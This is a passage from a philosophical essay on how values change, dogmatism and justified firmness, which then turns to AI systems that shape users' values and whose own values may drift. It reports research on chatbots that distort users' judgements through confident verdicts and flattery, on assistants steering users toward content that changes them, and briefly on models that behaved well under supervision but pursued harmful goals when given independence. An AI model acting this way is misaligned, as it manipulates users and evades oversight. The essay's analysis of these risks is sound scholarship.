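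A third reply is that we can compare two situations without a complete standard. This fits Khader's later work, in which, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she criticises Western feminists who demand "justice achievement" when "justice enhancement" may be what a woman's situation allows. In *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory, and "Other" Women's Power* (2017), Khader nonetheless rejects relativism and denies that respecting other women's agency means keeping silent about their oppression. We don't need a theory of the ideal marriage to see that the woman at risk of HIV would be better off with her own income and a safe place to go. She gains whatever weights we give health and safety, because she no longer has to sacrifice one for the other.

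Such a verdict is secure only if nothing important gets worse. Some women in lending programmes earn more money and then suffer more violence at home. To say whether they are better off overall, we would have to weigh income against safety, though it would be better to do something about the violence. Changes in values often involve such losses. Ruth's new priorities give her more time with friends but less standing in her profession, so we can't compare them with her old ones without a view about how much each matters. But we can compare the ways she and Sam might have been influenced. If Sam's sect let him read its critics and changed nothing else, he would be better placed to judge it, whatever he then decided about obedience.

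### A grammar for values

Edelman and colleagues try to use standards of this limited kind to design AI systems and institutions that respond to what people value. They think the usual ways of recording values fail. A preference can come from a value, an addiction or social pressure, and recording the preference does not show which. Written principles often leave out how values are related. If a student asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful does not settle whether the system should provide them.

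Their alternative is to use "thick models of value", which constrain what can count as a value without fixing which values people should hold. They compare this to a grammar, which constrains sentences while leaving people free to choose what to say, and to the type system of a programming language, which can reject an attempt to add a number to a name. They group the possible constraints under four headings:

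- What values are about. A value might have to be part of living well and not merely a means to something else. Acquiring wealth would then usually not count. (Moral Graph Elicitation takes this approach.)
- Connection with practice. A norm might have to be one that a community actually accepts, that helps people cooperate, or that came from a legitimate process. A value might have to come from grappling with real moral situations.
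- Basic fitness. Honesty benefits many people in many circumstances, while a local preference may not. A norm might also have to be one that people could justify to each other.
- Improvement. A new value might have to correct an error or omission in an old one, or include two conflicting values in the way Chang describes. A new norm might help a group reach better outcomes reliably.

Edelman and colleagues say that theories of improvement let them guard against harmful value drift while avoiding both imposition and dogmatism. Such theories describe what makes one value an improvement on another, from the perspective of the person who holds it or of the moral community, without naming the better values. They do not permanently protect existing values, since anyone may find an error in them.

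The claim about dogmatism is plausible, but the claim about imposition depends on how far the comparison with grammar holds. A grammar is neutral between a sentence and its denial, so "The children deserved it" and "The children did not deserve it" are equally grammatical. Requiring norms to be connected with practice can be neutral in the same way. The shaming was a real custom that residents accepted, so it would count as a norm, just as a false sentence is still a sentence. But if a norm must also come from a legitimate process, someone has to decide whether a process that ignored the children was legitimate.

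The other constraints are less like grammar. Ruth and her former colleagues may disagree about whether professional standing is part of living well, so a rule that only parts of living well count as values could settle their dispute by definition. As part of fitness, Edelman and colleagues include Scanlon's requirement that no one could reasonably reject a principle. This requirement counts heavily against the shaming, and that is a conclusion about content. The constraints also rank one value above another because it corrects a mistake, which grammar doesn't do with well-formed sentences.

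Edelman and colleagues criticise economists and philosophers who repair the preference approach by excluding uninformed or addicted choices. They ask what counts as full information, and accuse practitioners of smuggling in values while claiming to be neutral. One can also ask them what counts as an error, an omission or a better outcome for a group. They are more open about this than the people they criticise, because they say a theory has to take a stance on what values are. But they describe this stance as being about the form of values, although some of it is about their content.

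Rules of evidence in a court would be a better comparison. They affect who gets convicted without specifying who is guilty, and lawyers argue about them for that reason. Constraints on values can likewise favour some ways of life over others while leaving many open. Looking for improvements from the person's own perspective does protect against imposition, because someone who sees an error in their old value has their own reason to change it. The community's perspective offers less protection, since the town's would have favoured the shaming thirty years ago and the sect's still favours obedience.

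A constraint on form can easily become a preference for certain content. In one example from Edelman and colleagues, a user tells an AI assistant that they want to live healthily, and the assistant should find out what the user cares about, which might be vitality and joy in movement and not merely better biomarkers. Asking is a good idea, and many users would probably recognise themselves in that answer. But some people want longevity above all. If the assistant has a rule that longevity is only a means, and keeps steering these users towards joy, it imposes a value on them.

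## Moral dogmatism and justified firmness

A user who keeps wanting longevity above all else, whatever the assistant suggests, may have good reasons to resist or may be refusing to think. Moral dogmatism means holding values in a way that no reason or experience could change. Someone who cares enormously about a value, is sure of it and is right about it may or may not hold it dogmatically.

### How a value is held

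Katsafanas (2022), in *Philosophy of Devotion*, distinguishes how people hold a value from how much weight they give it. Peter Singer and the Catholic Church both give human life great weight. Singer argues that people in rich countries should give up restaurants and holidays to save the lives of the poor, and the Church lets patients forgo treatment that would burden their families excessively. But Singer will weigh a life against other goods, while the Church forbids the direct killing of an innocent person whatever anyone might gain by it. Psychologists call values held in the Church's way sacred, whether or not they are religious. On Katsafanas's account, people who hold a value sacred refuse to trade it for ordinary goods, refuse even to contemplate the trade, and stay committed whatever rational considerations they meet.

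Only the last of these amounts to dogmatism. Jeremy Ginges and Scott Atran asked 601 Israeli settlers whether any extreme circumstances would permit the Jewish people to give away part of the Land of Israel. Katsafanas reports that 46 per cent said no, and that offering money as part of a peace deal made settlers more hostile to the deal. This shows that they would not sell the land, which is no more dogmatic than a judge's refusal to take a bribe of any size. It leaves open whether an argument about history or scripture could change their minds.

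A person can be dogmatic about a belief they barely hold. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) describes Bill, who has to jump from the thirteenth floor of a burning building. He only half believes he has the nerve, but he thinks he will fail if he stops believing it, so he refuses to estimate the height or think about his fear of heights.

In *Can Closed-mindedness be an Intellectual Virtue?*, Battaly (2018) defines dogmatism as an unwillingness to engage seriously with relevant alternatives to a belief one already has. One example is a man who thinks criminals are irredeemable and scrolls past any article about helping prisoners return to society. People can be dogmatic about true beliefs too. An owner who won't listen to complaints about a well-behaved pet is right that the pet behaves well, but may never come to know that it does. Other dogmatic people notice the evidence against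 their belief and explain it away. Samuel Cartwright, a white American doctor in the nineteenth century, believed that slaves lacked agency, and he explained their escape attempts by inventing a mental disorder that supposedly caused them.

Some refusals to reconsider have a practical purpose. In another of Battaly's examples, someone who has promised to bring a pavlova to a party reads 20 recipes and ignores the other ten million. Battaly finds this case hard to classify, but the cook has closed the question only until the party. Similarly, Ruth might refuse to reconsider partnership every time a recruiter calls, because doing so would spoil the evenings she chose. She is dogmatic only if nothing could make her reopen the question.

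Loyalty is harder to separate from dogmatism. Katsafanas argues that it can be reasonable to be devoted to something in a way that resists rational criticism, because without devotion all of a person's commitments would weaken. *Identification, Alienation, and Devotion* (2025) contrasts this with Richard Moran's view that a person is alienated from an attitude that persists after their own reflection has shown it to be unjustified. Loyalty does not seem to need that much resistance to criticism. A man can stand by a friend through years of trouble without asking whether the friendship is worth it, and still end it on discovering that the friend beats his children.

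### Kripke's puzzle

In 1972 the philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument that knowledge itself justifies dogmatism. Here is a moral version:

1. I know that cruelty for fun is wrong.
2. If it is wrong, any argument that it is acceptable is misleading, because it leads to a false conclusion.
3. So I know that any such argument is misleading.
4. If I know that an action will have a certain result, and all that matters to me here is avoiding that result, I should resolve now not to take the action.
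5. If such an argument influenced me, I would lose a true belief or gain a false one, and that is the result I want to avoid.
6. So I should resolve now not to let any argument for cruelty influence me.

The second premise follows from what "misleading" means here. The third step relies on the principle that people know what they deduce from things they know. Some philosophers reject this principle, but it is hard to see how anyone could learn by deduction if it were false. The fourth premise is true only because it includes the assumption that nothing else matters. Most people also want to understand why cruelty is wrong and to be able to answer someone tempted by it, and ignoring every objection makes both harder.

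Gilbert Harman replied in 1973 that new evidence can remove the knowledge the argument starts from. Suppose a woman knows that her neighbour was right to break a promise, because he had to take his child to hospital. A doctor then tells her, mistakenly, that no child came in that night. She no longer knows that her neighbour was right, so she no longer knows that the doctor's evidence is misleading, and she cannot just ignore it.

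Kripke answered that he had meant a resolution made in advance. If the woman had resolved never to listen to anything against her neighbour, she would not have heard the doctor and might still have her knowledge. Harman's reply explains why she should take the evidence seriously once she has it, but not why she should have been willing to hear it.

Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, accepts the dogmatic conclusion in some cases. Zeno, an ancient Greek philosopher, argued that nothing moves. People can find every step of such an argument compelling, fail to spot the mistake, and still know that things move. Fantl thinks the same can happen with controversial claims, such as those about vaccines or the assassination of John F. Kennedy. By contrast, Battaly reports Quassim Cassam's view that someone who dismisses relevant evidence they cannot refute loses their justification,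 and therefore their knowledge.

Fantl seems right that a clever argument for being cruel for fun almost certainly contains a mistake, and that nobody has to find the mistake before rejecting the conclusion. But only people who actually know that a conclusion is false may ignore arguments for it on this basis. A resident of the town who felt certain that the children deserved shaming could have followed the same six steps from a false belief. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* distinguishes what someone should do given the facts from what they should do given what they can tell. If the cup in front of a gravely ill woman contains a cure, then given the facts she should drink from it, even if she has no idea that the cure is there. Fantl acknowledges that his advice is complete only for people who can work out whether they know something, and in a dispute about values the two sides usually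 disagree about which of them does.

### Huckleberry Finn and Himmler

People whose principles are wrong need something to correct them. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) considers whether sympathy can do this. He uses "sympathy" to mean any fellow feeling, such as pity or a reluctance to cause harm.

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up among slave owners and believes he is wronging the woman who owns Jim. He sets off to report Jim, but when two slave hunters ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he says white. Every reason Huck can think of favours giving Jim up, and he has only his feelings against it. He thinks he has acted wrongly out of weakness.

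Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, is the opposite case. Bennett argues that he had moral principles, though vile ones, and followed them despite some sympathy for the people he murdered. Himmler praised SS generals for seeing hundreds of corpses and remaining "decent fellows", and called the killing a great burden on him. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed to this inner conflict.

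Bennett thinks that both should have used their sympathy to revise their principles. This never occurs to Huck, who gives up on morality and decides to do "whichever come handiest at the time". Bennett considers this a mistake because principles can guide people when they are angry or depressed and feel little for others. He doesn't give sympathy "a blank cheque" either, since a mother whose sick child screams at the sight of a doctor should still let the doctor examine the child.

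Himmler's case also shows that a person can feel the force of an objection and still be dogmatic. Because he treated his distress as something greatness required, he did not count even extreme horror as a reason to doubt the policy.

### Arguments, feelings and other people

Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, objects that Huck's sympathies are an unreliable check because the morality they are supposed to correct has shaped them. When Jim talks about stealing his children out of slavery, Huck feels sorry for their owner, not for the children. Later, Huck helps Tom Sawyer turn Jim's imprisonment into a game. He shows Jim no sympathy, even when they fill his cabin with rats and hide a piece of a brass candlestick in his food, which badly damages his teeth.

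Clarke rightly concludes that people need conscious moral deliberation to overcome wrong assumptions, but when Huck deliberates on the raft, he concludes that he should betray Jim. He learns more by paying attention to Jim. Huck grew up believing that black people care less about their families than white people do. Then he overhears Jim grieving for his wife and children, and decides that Jim cares just as much. If he had let this count against what he had learned at home, he might have begun to doubt slavery. Instead he eventually decides that Jim is "white inside", which lets him treat Jim as an exception and keep his general belief about black people.

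A person needs to be open to arguments, feelings and other people, because any one of them can expose a mistake in the others. Listening to other people matters most when the value concerns how to treat them, since they know things about their lives that nobody else can work out. Cardiff University's *What is Closed-Mindedness?* (2017) gives the example of a woman who dismisses what poor Americans say about their poverty because she assumes they want to protect their benefits. She could read widely on the economics of poverty and still be closed-minded, because she dismisses what poor people say about it.

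### Giving way too easily

Fantl defines open-mindedness towards an argument as being willing to lower one's confidence if, after some time, every step seems compelling and one cannot find a flaw. Someone who took this attitude to every argument would be easy to manipulate. When Sam first met the sect, he was a student and the recruiter may have had twenty years' practice. If Sam had to give up his independence because he lost the debate, his values would depend on who was the better debater.

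Battaly argues that closed-mindedness can even be a virtue in an environment full of falsehoods, such as the state in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Someone there who knows that two and two make four should refuse to engage seriously with official claims that they make five, because she risks coming to believe them and has better uses for her time. This advice is sound for her, but Sam's leader can give it too, simply by telling members that the outside world is full of lies. They would be wrong to follow it, because the sect, not the outside world, is keeping information from them, but they may not be able to tell.

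Putting off the decision often helps. Nathan Ballantyne suggests that someone can be open-minded by continuing to think about an argument without having decided whether they would lower their confidence if they found no flaw. Fantl replies that a person who says they would "have to see" whether to rob a bank with an unarmed guard and an open vault is already willing to rob it. But an undecided person can still discuss the argument with others before acting. Sam could have told the recruiter that he had no answer yet, gone home, and talked to people who had left the sect, and an honest recruiter would have had little reason to object.

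### Rawls's provisional fixed points

Rawls treated some convictions, such as the belief that religious intolerance is unjust, as "provisional fixed points", a middle position between ignoring arguments and giving in to them. He expected an acceptable theory of justice to fit these convictions, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also allowed that reflection might radically change a person's sense of justice.

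Probability helps explain why this is reasonable. Suppose someone presents a valid argument that slavery is just, with five premises that each seem 90 per cent likely to be true. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that at least one premise is false is then at most 50 per cent, so the conclusion must be at least 50 per cent likely. A listener who is 99 per cent sure that slavery is unjust therefore has to revise something. If the listener keeps the premises at 90 per cent, confidence that slavery is unjust must fall to 50 per cent or less. But lowering confidence in each premise to about 80 per cent can be enough to keep that conviction at 99 per cent. If the listener had little independent support for the premises, this is the more sensible change, even before anyone knows which premise is false.

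A slaveholder could respond to an abolitionist's argument in the same way, so this reasoning does not show whose fixed points are correct. It does make dogmatism harder to sustain, because each new argument or escape by an enslaved person would force him to doubt something else he believed, and eventually he would have to invent explanations as Cartwright did. His conviction is provisional only if he would give it up at some point, instead of keeping it no matter how many other beliefs he had to doubt. Without this condition, the complaint that reflective equilibrium is too conservative would fully apply to fixed points.

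### Whether further questions would change the answer

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, proposes describing a secure judgement as one in "erotetic equilibrium" (from the Greek for questioning). This means the person would still make it whichever of an appropriate range of questions they took up, though they need not have considered those questions already. For example, someone who has stocked their fridge with care can eat whatever is in it, because they would probably make the same choice after considering questions about health and the trouble of going shopping. They probably would not if the fridge contained only cake and champagne.

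Nobody can keep asking questions forever, so Koralus says people should seek this equilibrium only "weakly". At a minimum, they have to respond when a question comes up that would change their view. Some questions are also outside the appropriate range. Scientists don't have to prove that no evil demon is deceiving them, and a woman enjoying dinner with friends doesn't have to ask whether she would like the people at another table even more. Koralus says this isn't dogmatic, provided she would recognise the other table as better if she did consider it.

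Justified firmness can be told from dogmatism by how a person treats hard questions about their values. Someone who values honesty may keep the value because it survives questions about whether to lie to a murderer or to comfort the dying, while a dogmatist keeps it because they never let those questions matter. The two may look equally firm until someone raises such questions.

Questions can also be used to manipulate people. In Koralus's example, a hungry customer would choose fish and vegetables on reflection, but a delivery service asks whether they have seen what is most popular today. Afraid of missing out, the customer orders something else. Koralus therefore requires anyone who raises questions, whether a person or an AI system, to try to help the other reach a stable view. A good philosophy tutor does this by making sure that students face the central questions, even if their answers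 differ from the tutor's.

Someone still has to decide which questions are appropriate. Koralus relies on communities of truth-seekers to work this out over time, and accepts that nobody can settle it completely. But Sam's sect might call itself such a community and rule out questions about the leader. The monk who has read his order's critics has better grounds for calling his view secure, because the people with the most reason to doubt it helped choose the questions. A stable view can still be wrong. In the town that blames whole families, the thief's son might answer every question he could think of and still believe he deserves the blame.

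### How firmly each account lets people hold a value

The main accounts of improvement differ in what they require before someone should give up a value.

| Account | When a person may keep a value |
|---|---|
| Approval by the earlier self | Almost always, unless they already wanted to lose it |
| Approval by the later self | Only until a change that they would be content with afterwards |
| Reflective equilibrium | Until it fits worse with their other judgements and theories than an alternative does |
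| Idealised advisor | As long as a better informed version of them would want them to have it |
| Transition argument | Until someone shows that moving to another view would be a gain |
| Justification to everyone affected | As long as its demands on others are justifiable to them; purely personal ideals are exempt |
| Learning from experience | As long as it works when people live by it and those affected can object |

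Requiring the earlier self's approval encourages dogmatism, while relying on the later self's approval is most open to manipulation. Transition arguments protect better against a skilled recruiter than a rule that people must give up whatever they cannot defend. To justify changing Sam's mind, the recruiter would have to identify an error in his old view that the new one corrects, not just win the debate. The same standard lets people keep a bad value until someone finds a better one, which can take a long time. In the town, children suffered because of that delay, so their objections should have counted before anyone had a complete alternative.

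## Telling learning from distortion when AI is involved

An AI system can change what its users value, and the values its developers trained into it can also change. Companies that build these systems face the problem of judging both kinds of change. Either can go wrong without the other. For example, a chatbot whose own values stay the same can still talk a user out of a good value.

### The same kidney, a few days later

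A developer who wants an AI system to follow people's moral views has to decide what to do when those views change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often they do. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two imagined patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and drinks per day before diagnosis. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout changed so that people would not recognise them. The five sessions took up to two weeks in total, and the results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three of them.

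On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. People who took more facts into account changed their answers more often, as did people who took longer to decide, though to a smaller extent. Keswani and colleagues infer that the changes were not just random noise. That seems right, but it doesn't show that participants were learning, because people whose values stay the same also waver over close calls. Someone who answers the same question in two ways in one sitting is unlikely to have gained a new value and lost it within the hour.

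Keswani and colleagues found some evidence of slower shifts. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and a person's models were less similar when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). They then trained three kinds of AI model to predict the answers, and the error rate was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest.

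Part of that gap was unavoidable. If someone gives their less usual answer to a question a fifth of the time, a model that always predicts the same answer will be wrong at least a fifth of the time. But in three of four comparisons, errors for the least steady group also grew as time passed after training. Constant noise would not cause this, although increasing tiredness might.

Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow changes that come from reflection or new experience, and to ignore those that come from fatigue, lapses of attention or bias. Rawls's test for considered judgements similarly leaves out judgements made in poor conditions. The distinction is hard to apply when only people's choices are visible. Many of the steadier participants came to rely on fewer facts. A participant who stops considering obesity by the third session may be bored, or may have concluded that obesity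 should not affect who gets a kidney, and the choices look the same either way. Keswani and colleagues therefore conclude that developers need to know people's reasons as well as their choices. The interviews in Moral Graph Elicitation were meant to find out those kinds of reasons.

### Asking a chatbot who is right

AI systems can also change people's minds. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites two experiments. In one, writing with the help of an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In the other, short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Most people would welcome the second result, so the number of minds an AI system changes does not measure the harm it does.

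In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to separate harmful influence from learning in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in December 2025. Claude is a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read and rated the conversations.

Sharma and colleagues rated conversations for both potential and actual distortion of the user's values. A conversation had the potential for distortion if the user handed moral judgements over to the chatbot. The rating was mild if the user occasionally asked its opinion and severe if they said they trusted only its ethical guidance. Actual distortion required evidence that the user had adopted a value from the conversation and later regretted or disowned it because of the chatbot's influence. The researchers counted a change as genuine learning if the user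 thought the chatbot's view over and felt that the new position was their own. Signs of this included arguing back and saying "I've decided" instead of "you convinced me".

Severe potential for distorted value judgements appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Topic made a large difference. At least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, including distorted beliefs and actions, appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. Typically, a user asked for a verdict on a partner or relative, the chatbot called that person something like "toxic" or "narcissistic", and the user accepted it. Users rarely pushed back. (The ratings are approximate. Claude's were within one level of a human's over 95 per cent of the time, but there were only four levels.)

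The researchers found no actual distortion of values in this sample, but their test could miss it. The test resembles approval by the later self, combined with Christman's question of whether a person feels alienated from a value on learning how it arose. Sam would pass both parts, and so would a user whom a chatbot had persuaded so completely that they never questioned the change. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this problem and compare it to people losing themselves in a relationship and noticing only years later.

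For factual beliefs, the researchers counted a distortion whenever a conversation led the user to hold a false belief, whether or not the user regretted it. They found this in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about one in 2,000. Most of these users went on believing what they had been told, so a test that required regret would have missed most of the cases. But while researchers can check a claim about government surveillance against the facts, they have no agreed facts for checking a new view of loyalty or forgiveness.

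The signs of learning can mislead in the other direction. Pete, who resented his family until a social worker put his hidden assumption into words, might well have told her "you convinced me". The signs also rest on the view that people have to discover their values for themselves. That view fits Ammann's emphasis on self-determination, but a user who looks to scripture or a respected teacher for moral guidance may not share it.

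Suppose Ruth had asked a chatbot about her colleagues, and it had told her confidently that they were using her. If she then left the firm and was always glad she did, nothing went wrong by the researchers' test. But whether she learned anything depends on whether her colleagues really were using her, which the chatbot could not verify.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. This sample did include cases of actual value distortion. Users rated those well below average, which is expected because a case counts only if the user regrets it. But they rated conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion above average. A company that trained its chatbot only to earn immediate approval might therefore train it to give verdicts.

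### Which of a user's selves an assistant should serve

A developer might try to prevent such influence by defining the system's goal more carefully. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compared eight ways to define alignment with a person whose preferences can change. They found that each either permits influence the person would not want or is too cautious.

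An invented example shows why. A user values careful reporting. Their news assistant can go on supplying it, which the user's present values score at 5 a day. Or it can supply angry commentary, which those values score at 1 a day. After one day of commentary, the user's values change, and the new values score it at 10 a day. Here are the totals over ten days:

| Whose values count | Careful reporting | Angry commentary |
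|---|---|---|
| Those the user has at the time | 50 | 91 |
| Those the user ends up with | 50 | 100 |
| Those the user started with | 50 | 10 |

Under the first two definitions, the assistant should change the user. The third protects the user from this. But if the commentary were jazz and the user were Ammann's Daniel, who was bored by jazz until he learned to hear what was in it, the scores could be exactly the same, and the third definition would keep him from ever learning. The scores therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

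Other definitions depend on what would have happened without the assistant. One lets the assistant serve only the values that the user would have developed anyway. This rules out much manipulation, but it also prevents the assistant from helping someone whose values were already getting worse. Nor can anyone observe how a person would have developed without the assistant. A stricter definition permits influence only if all the person's selves along the way prefer the result to what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing. A single self that disagrees can then block a change that nearly everyone would call learning.

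Carroll and colleagues conclude that a straightforward solution may not exist, though they do not prove that every possible definition must fail. Like Pettigrew's weights, a score for each self does not reflect how the later self came about.

### Assistants that hold people to their past values

An assistant that always served the values a user started with would be an extreme case of value lock-in, in which values become so entrenched that people cannot revise them when they should. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mathematical model of how assistants could cause lock-in by accident. In the model, each user has an assistant that learns the user's values from past behaviour and pulls the user towards what it has learned. Meanwhile, society changes, and so do the values that would serve the user best.

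The model represents values as positions in a space. V is the user's position, M is the assistant's picture of it, and E is the position that best fits current society. Leaving out the influence of friends and random exploration, each moves as follows:

Change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

Change in M = λ(V − M)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, w is how quickly the user learns from society, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the user. If society moves at a steady speed v, the user ends up following it at a fixed distance:

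Distance behind = v(α + λ) / (λw)

With w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, two of the default values in the simulations, a user who gets no pull from the assistant lags behind society by as much as society moves in 20 steps. The lag rises to 40 steps with the default pull of 0.1, and to 120 with a pull of 0.5. Faster updating reduces it. With the pull still at 0.5, raising λ to 0.5 brings the lag back down to 40 steps. In this model, any pull leaves people further behind, so the best fixed strength is zero.

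The effect can also spread to society. If norms partly follow what people already value, norms will change more slowly when people do. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. Users may not notice that anything is wrong, because they trust an assistant that agrees with them, and flattery makes the mismatch harder to see.

"Lock-in" slightly overstates what the basic equations describe, because after a single sudden change in society the user always catches up eventually, though a strong pull can make this very slow. The result also depends heavily on the definition of α, which covers both how faithfully an assistant reflects a user's values and how much it influences them. These can differ, since a good secretary can know exactly what her employer cares about without making him care about it more.

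The model's most important assumption is that society moves in the right direction. If Sam had used such an assistant when he joined the sect, it would have pulled him back towards independent judgement, and in the model this would count as a failure to adapt to his new surroundings. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that they do not distinguish adaptive from harmful drift, and that holding on to old values could protect people if, for example, respect for human rights were eroding. So the model shows that such an assistant slows change, but not whether slowing it is bad.

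The same assumption limits their remedy, adaptive alignment. The assistant would weaken its pull whenever the user's values were far from E, and strengthen it again once the user had caught up. This requires measuring how far the user's values are from the ones the user ought to have. They concede that a real system would need some substitute for that measurement. If the substitute were what most people around the user think, an assistant in the town thirty years ago would have weakened its pull on anyone who already doubted the shaming, so that they could fit in with their neighbours.

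### Whether a system's own values can stay fixed

The values that a company trains into an AI system can fall behind in the same way as a user's. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that fixed values alone cannot keep an increasingly capable and independent system aligned. The argument has four main steps:

1. Records of what people choose do not settle what they ought to choose.
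2. Values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, so no single formula can rank every conflict between them correctly.
3. AI systems change the world they operate in, so any fixed statement of values will come to fit it badly.
4. The known remedies for these problems undermine one another. For example, developers can give a system several goals instead of one formula, but those goals may change their meaning as the world changes.

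To illustrate the third step, Spizzirri imagines an assistant trained to get users' consent before it takes important actions. Over time, users come to trust it so much that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant still gets explicit approval, but users may no longer be giving it freely. Spizzirri thinks the concept of consent has split into explicit approval and free approval. But it seems at least as natural to say that people always knew manipulation could invalidate consent, and that the assistant applied an old value badly. The argument is therefore stronger against fixed rules and scoring formulas than against fixed general values that a system applies with judgement.

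Spizzirri argues that regular retraining does not solve the problem, because each round only produces "a fresher dead snapshot". That may be good enough for simple tools under human supervision. But a highly independent system would need values that keep developing through contact with people, moral argument and the consequences of its actions, and would need to be able to revise its moral concepts as well as its goals.

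Spizzirri admits that such a system's values might diverge from human ones in ways that are hard to detect, and that someone might manipulate their development. He lists how to tell healthy development from drift or manipulation as an open question. Spizzirri hopes that researchers could watch the process and step in, as psychologists do when a child's moral development goes wrong. But psychologists start with a fairly good idea of what a decent adult is like. Researchers would need a similar idea of what an AI system's values should become, and a disagreement about a new value would put that idea in doubt. Spizzirri also recognises that rules for monitoring the system could go out of date.

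### What Anthropic's constitution permits

Anthropic has published its own answer to the question in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which describes the values the company wants Claude to have. (Carlsmith is the philosopher who doubted that a person has a single idealised self.) In a passage that Tomašev and colleagues quote, the constitution contrasts clear rules, which are predictable but can work badly when followed rigidly, with judgement, which "can adapt to novel situations".

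The constitution allows Claude's ethics to develop. Anthropic does not want them limited by its own mistakes or by those of the period in which Claude was made. If Claude comes to understand some moral question better than people do, Anthropic hopes it will use legitimate argument to help them understand it too.

The authors want this growth to stay within what deep strands of the human ethical tradition would recognise and endorse. Like coherent extrapolated volition, this standard relies on how people's ideals would develop, but it leaves interpretation to judgement rather than calculation. The authors also hope that Claude will endorse its values on reflection, but because training on the document helped to produce that endorsement, they do not treat it as strong evidence that the values are right. The same caution applies to Sam's approval of the sect.

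Claude has much less freedom to act on new moral conclusions than to reach them. It is meant to keep a strong default of behaving conventionally, and to treat any conclusion that seriously conflicts with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. A few prohibitions are absolute. Claude should also not undermine legitimate human oversight, even if it is confident in its own ethical reasoning.

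Someone still has to decide which parts of a tradition are fundamental. Many long-lived traditions accepted slavery, and their own members later found reasons within them to reject it. An assistant that respected such a tradition as it stood in 1750 would have judged slavery very differently from one that respected the reasons the tradition's critics were beginning to give. Separating thought from conduct also has a drawback. If Claude reached a correct moral view that most people still rejected, it could argue for the view but would mostly keep acting as they expected.

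### Old mistakes and unnoticed drift

If a company had trained an AI system in the town thirty years ago and then fixed its values, the system might still be advising parents to keep their children away from those born outside marriage. If many people relied on it, it could have helped keep the custom alive. People who want AI values to remain open to revision can point to many such mistakes.

One argument for fixing an AI system's values is that social pressure could distort them. Spizzirri wants values to form under continuing social pressure, and the user ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied give some idea of that pressure. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations in which the chatbot could distort their judgement. A system that kept revising its values in response to approval might slowly come to value flattery and regard this as moral growth. Its developers might not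 notice, since each change would be small and its users would be pleased.

Spizzirri cites tests in which models that had behaved well under supervision pursued harmful goals when given tools and more independence. These tests are a reason not to rely on good behaviour during training, but they don't support preferring open values, because a system whose values kept changing could also behave well while people were watching.

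For current AI systems, revising values in stages seems better than either extreme. Developers could let a system propose and argue for changes to its values, but adopt them only after people outside the company, including those affected, had examined the reasons. Spizzirri would object that the values are still fixed between revisions. That is true, and some mistakes would last longer as a result, but developers could also undo a revision that turned out badly.

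Revision in stages also lets developers keep the earlier version of a model and put the same questions, facts and arguments to both versions, which is impossible with Ruth or Sam. The change looks more like learning if the earlier version also comes to accept the new value once it has the relevant facts, and more like what happened to Sam if it accepts the value only after long training on users' approval. Agreement between the versions would still not be proof, because two models that learned from the same town could agree that the children deserved it.
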